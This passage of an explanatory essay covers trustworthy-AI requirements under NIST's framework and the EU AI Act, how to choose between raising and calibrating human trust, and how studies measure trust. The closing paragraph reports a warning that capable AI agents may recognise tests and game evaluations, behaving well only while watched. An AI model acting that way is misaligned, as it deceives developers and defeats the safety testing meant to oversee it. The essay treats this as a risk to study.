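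### From research goals to requirements

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework places robustness under "valid and reliable", the first characteristic on its list for trustworthy AI. The level of autonomy isn't on the list, although the framework covers human oversight elsewhere. NIST also warns that the characteristics can conflict and that an organisation has to weigh them for each use.

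The European Union's AI Act makes similar properties legal requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee, override and stop the system, and stay aware that they may tend to rely on it too much. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Systems used only for military purposes are exempt, so the Act would not apply to ACE's fighter jets.

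Under the 2024 text of the Act, these articles apply from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, so the original dates may no longer apply.

Article 14 shows how hard it is to write such a duty, because a stop button and a warning about overreliance are easy to inspect but don't establish that people will notice a failure. Few of the testers in Anthropic's study refused a dangerous command, although they could. To find out whether oversight works, a regulator would have to plant failures and count how many of them people catch.

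### Which target to choose

The targets can conflict, as an invented example shows. Suppose a delivery robot makes half of its crossings after dark. On its own, it succeeds 98% of the time by day and 80% at night. When the dispatcher steers it, it succeeds 92% of the time at any hour.

| How the dispatcher uses the robot | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Never lets it cross alone | 92% |
| Always lets it cross alone | 89% |
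| Lets it cross alone only by day | 95% |

Raising trust is a sensible target only after someone has shown that people rely on the machine too little. Persuading a sceptical dispatcher to trust the robot completely would lower the overall success rate from 92% to 89%, whereas calibrating the dispatcher's trust would raise it to 95%. But if better headlights brought the robot's success rate at night up to 94%, the robot would outperform the dispatcher at all hours. Raising trust would then be the right aim and would bring the overall success rate to 96%.

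Calibrating trust can also lower it. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers judged two AI agents by whether the agents had identified the relevant aircraft and made suitable plans. The controllers often found that the agents fell short of good practice, and based their trust on those findings. A programme that aimed to increase trust would have to count this as a setback, even though the displays had helped experts find real faults.

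Of the three targets, team results are the hardest to raise without a real improvement, but measuring them is slow and expensive. Fighter pilots can't fight real battles to test an autopilot, so researchers need substitutes. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review, describes questionnaires as efficient but imperfectly related to whether people rely on a system. If a programme's funding depended on questionnaire scores, it could perhaps raise them more cheaply by polishing the display than by improving the machine.

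Physiological measures don't remove this problem. Highland and colleagues validated theirs against questionnaires, so agreement with the questionnaires can't show that the physiological measures capture appropriate trust any better. Physiological data can also be hard to collect. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, lost much of their wrist-sensor data because of the simulator's metal shell.

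Scielzo and Lin built a better safeguard into their experiment by varying the machine's accuracy. Twenty-eight people, half of them military pilots, directed four uncrewed aircraft from an F-16 simulator. A tablet displayed the system's confidence that each of five signals came from a real target rather than a decoy, and in some missions the researchers made these figures misleading. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 throughout, and the tablet prompted them after 45 seconds without a rating. Scielzo and Lin conclude that the ratings are a useful indicator of trust. With this design, researchers could identify a display that failed by keeping trust high even when its figures were wrong.

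Tests of the machine can also become proxies. The AI Forge report warns that capable agents may learn to recognise a test environment and "game" the evaluation. A failed safety test gives a developer good reason to hold a model back, but a pass is weaker evidence of safety, because the model might have recognised the test and behaved well only during it.
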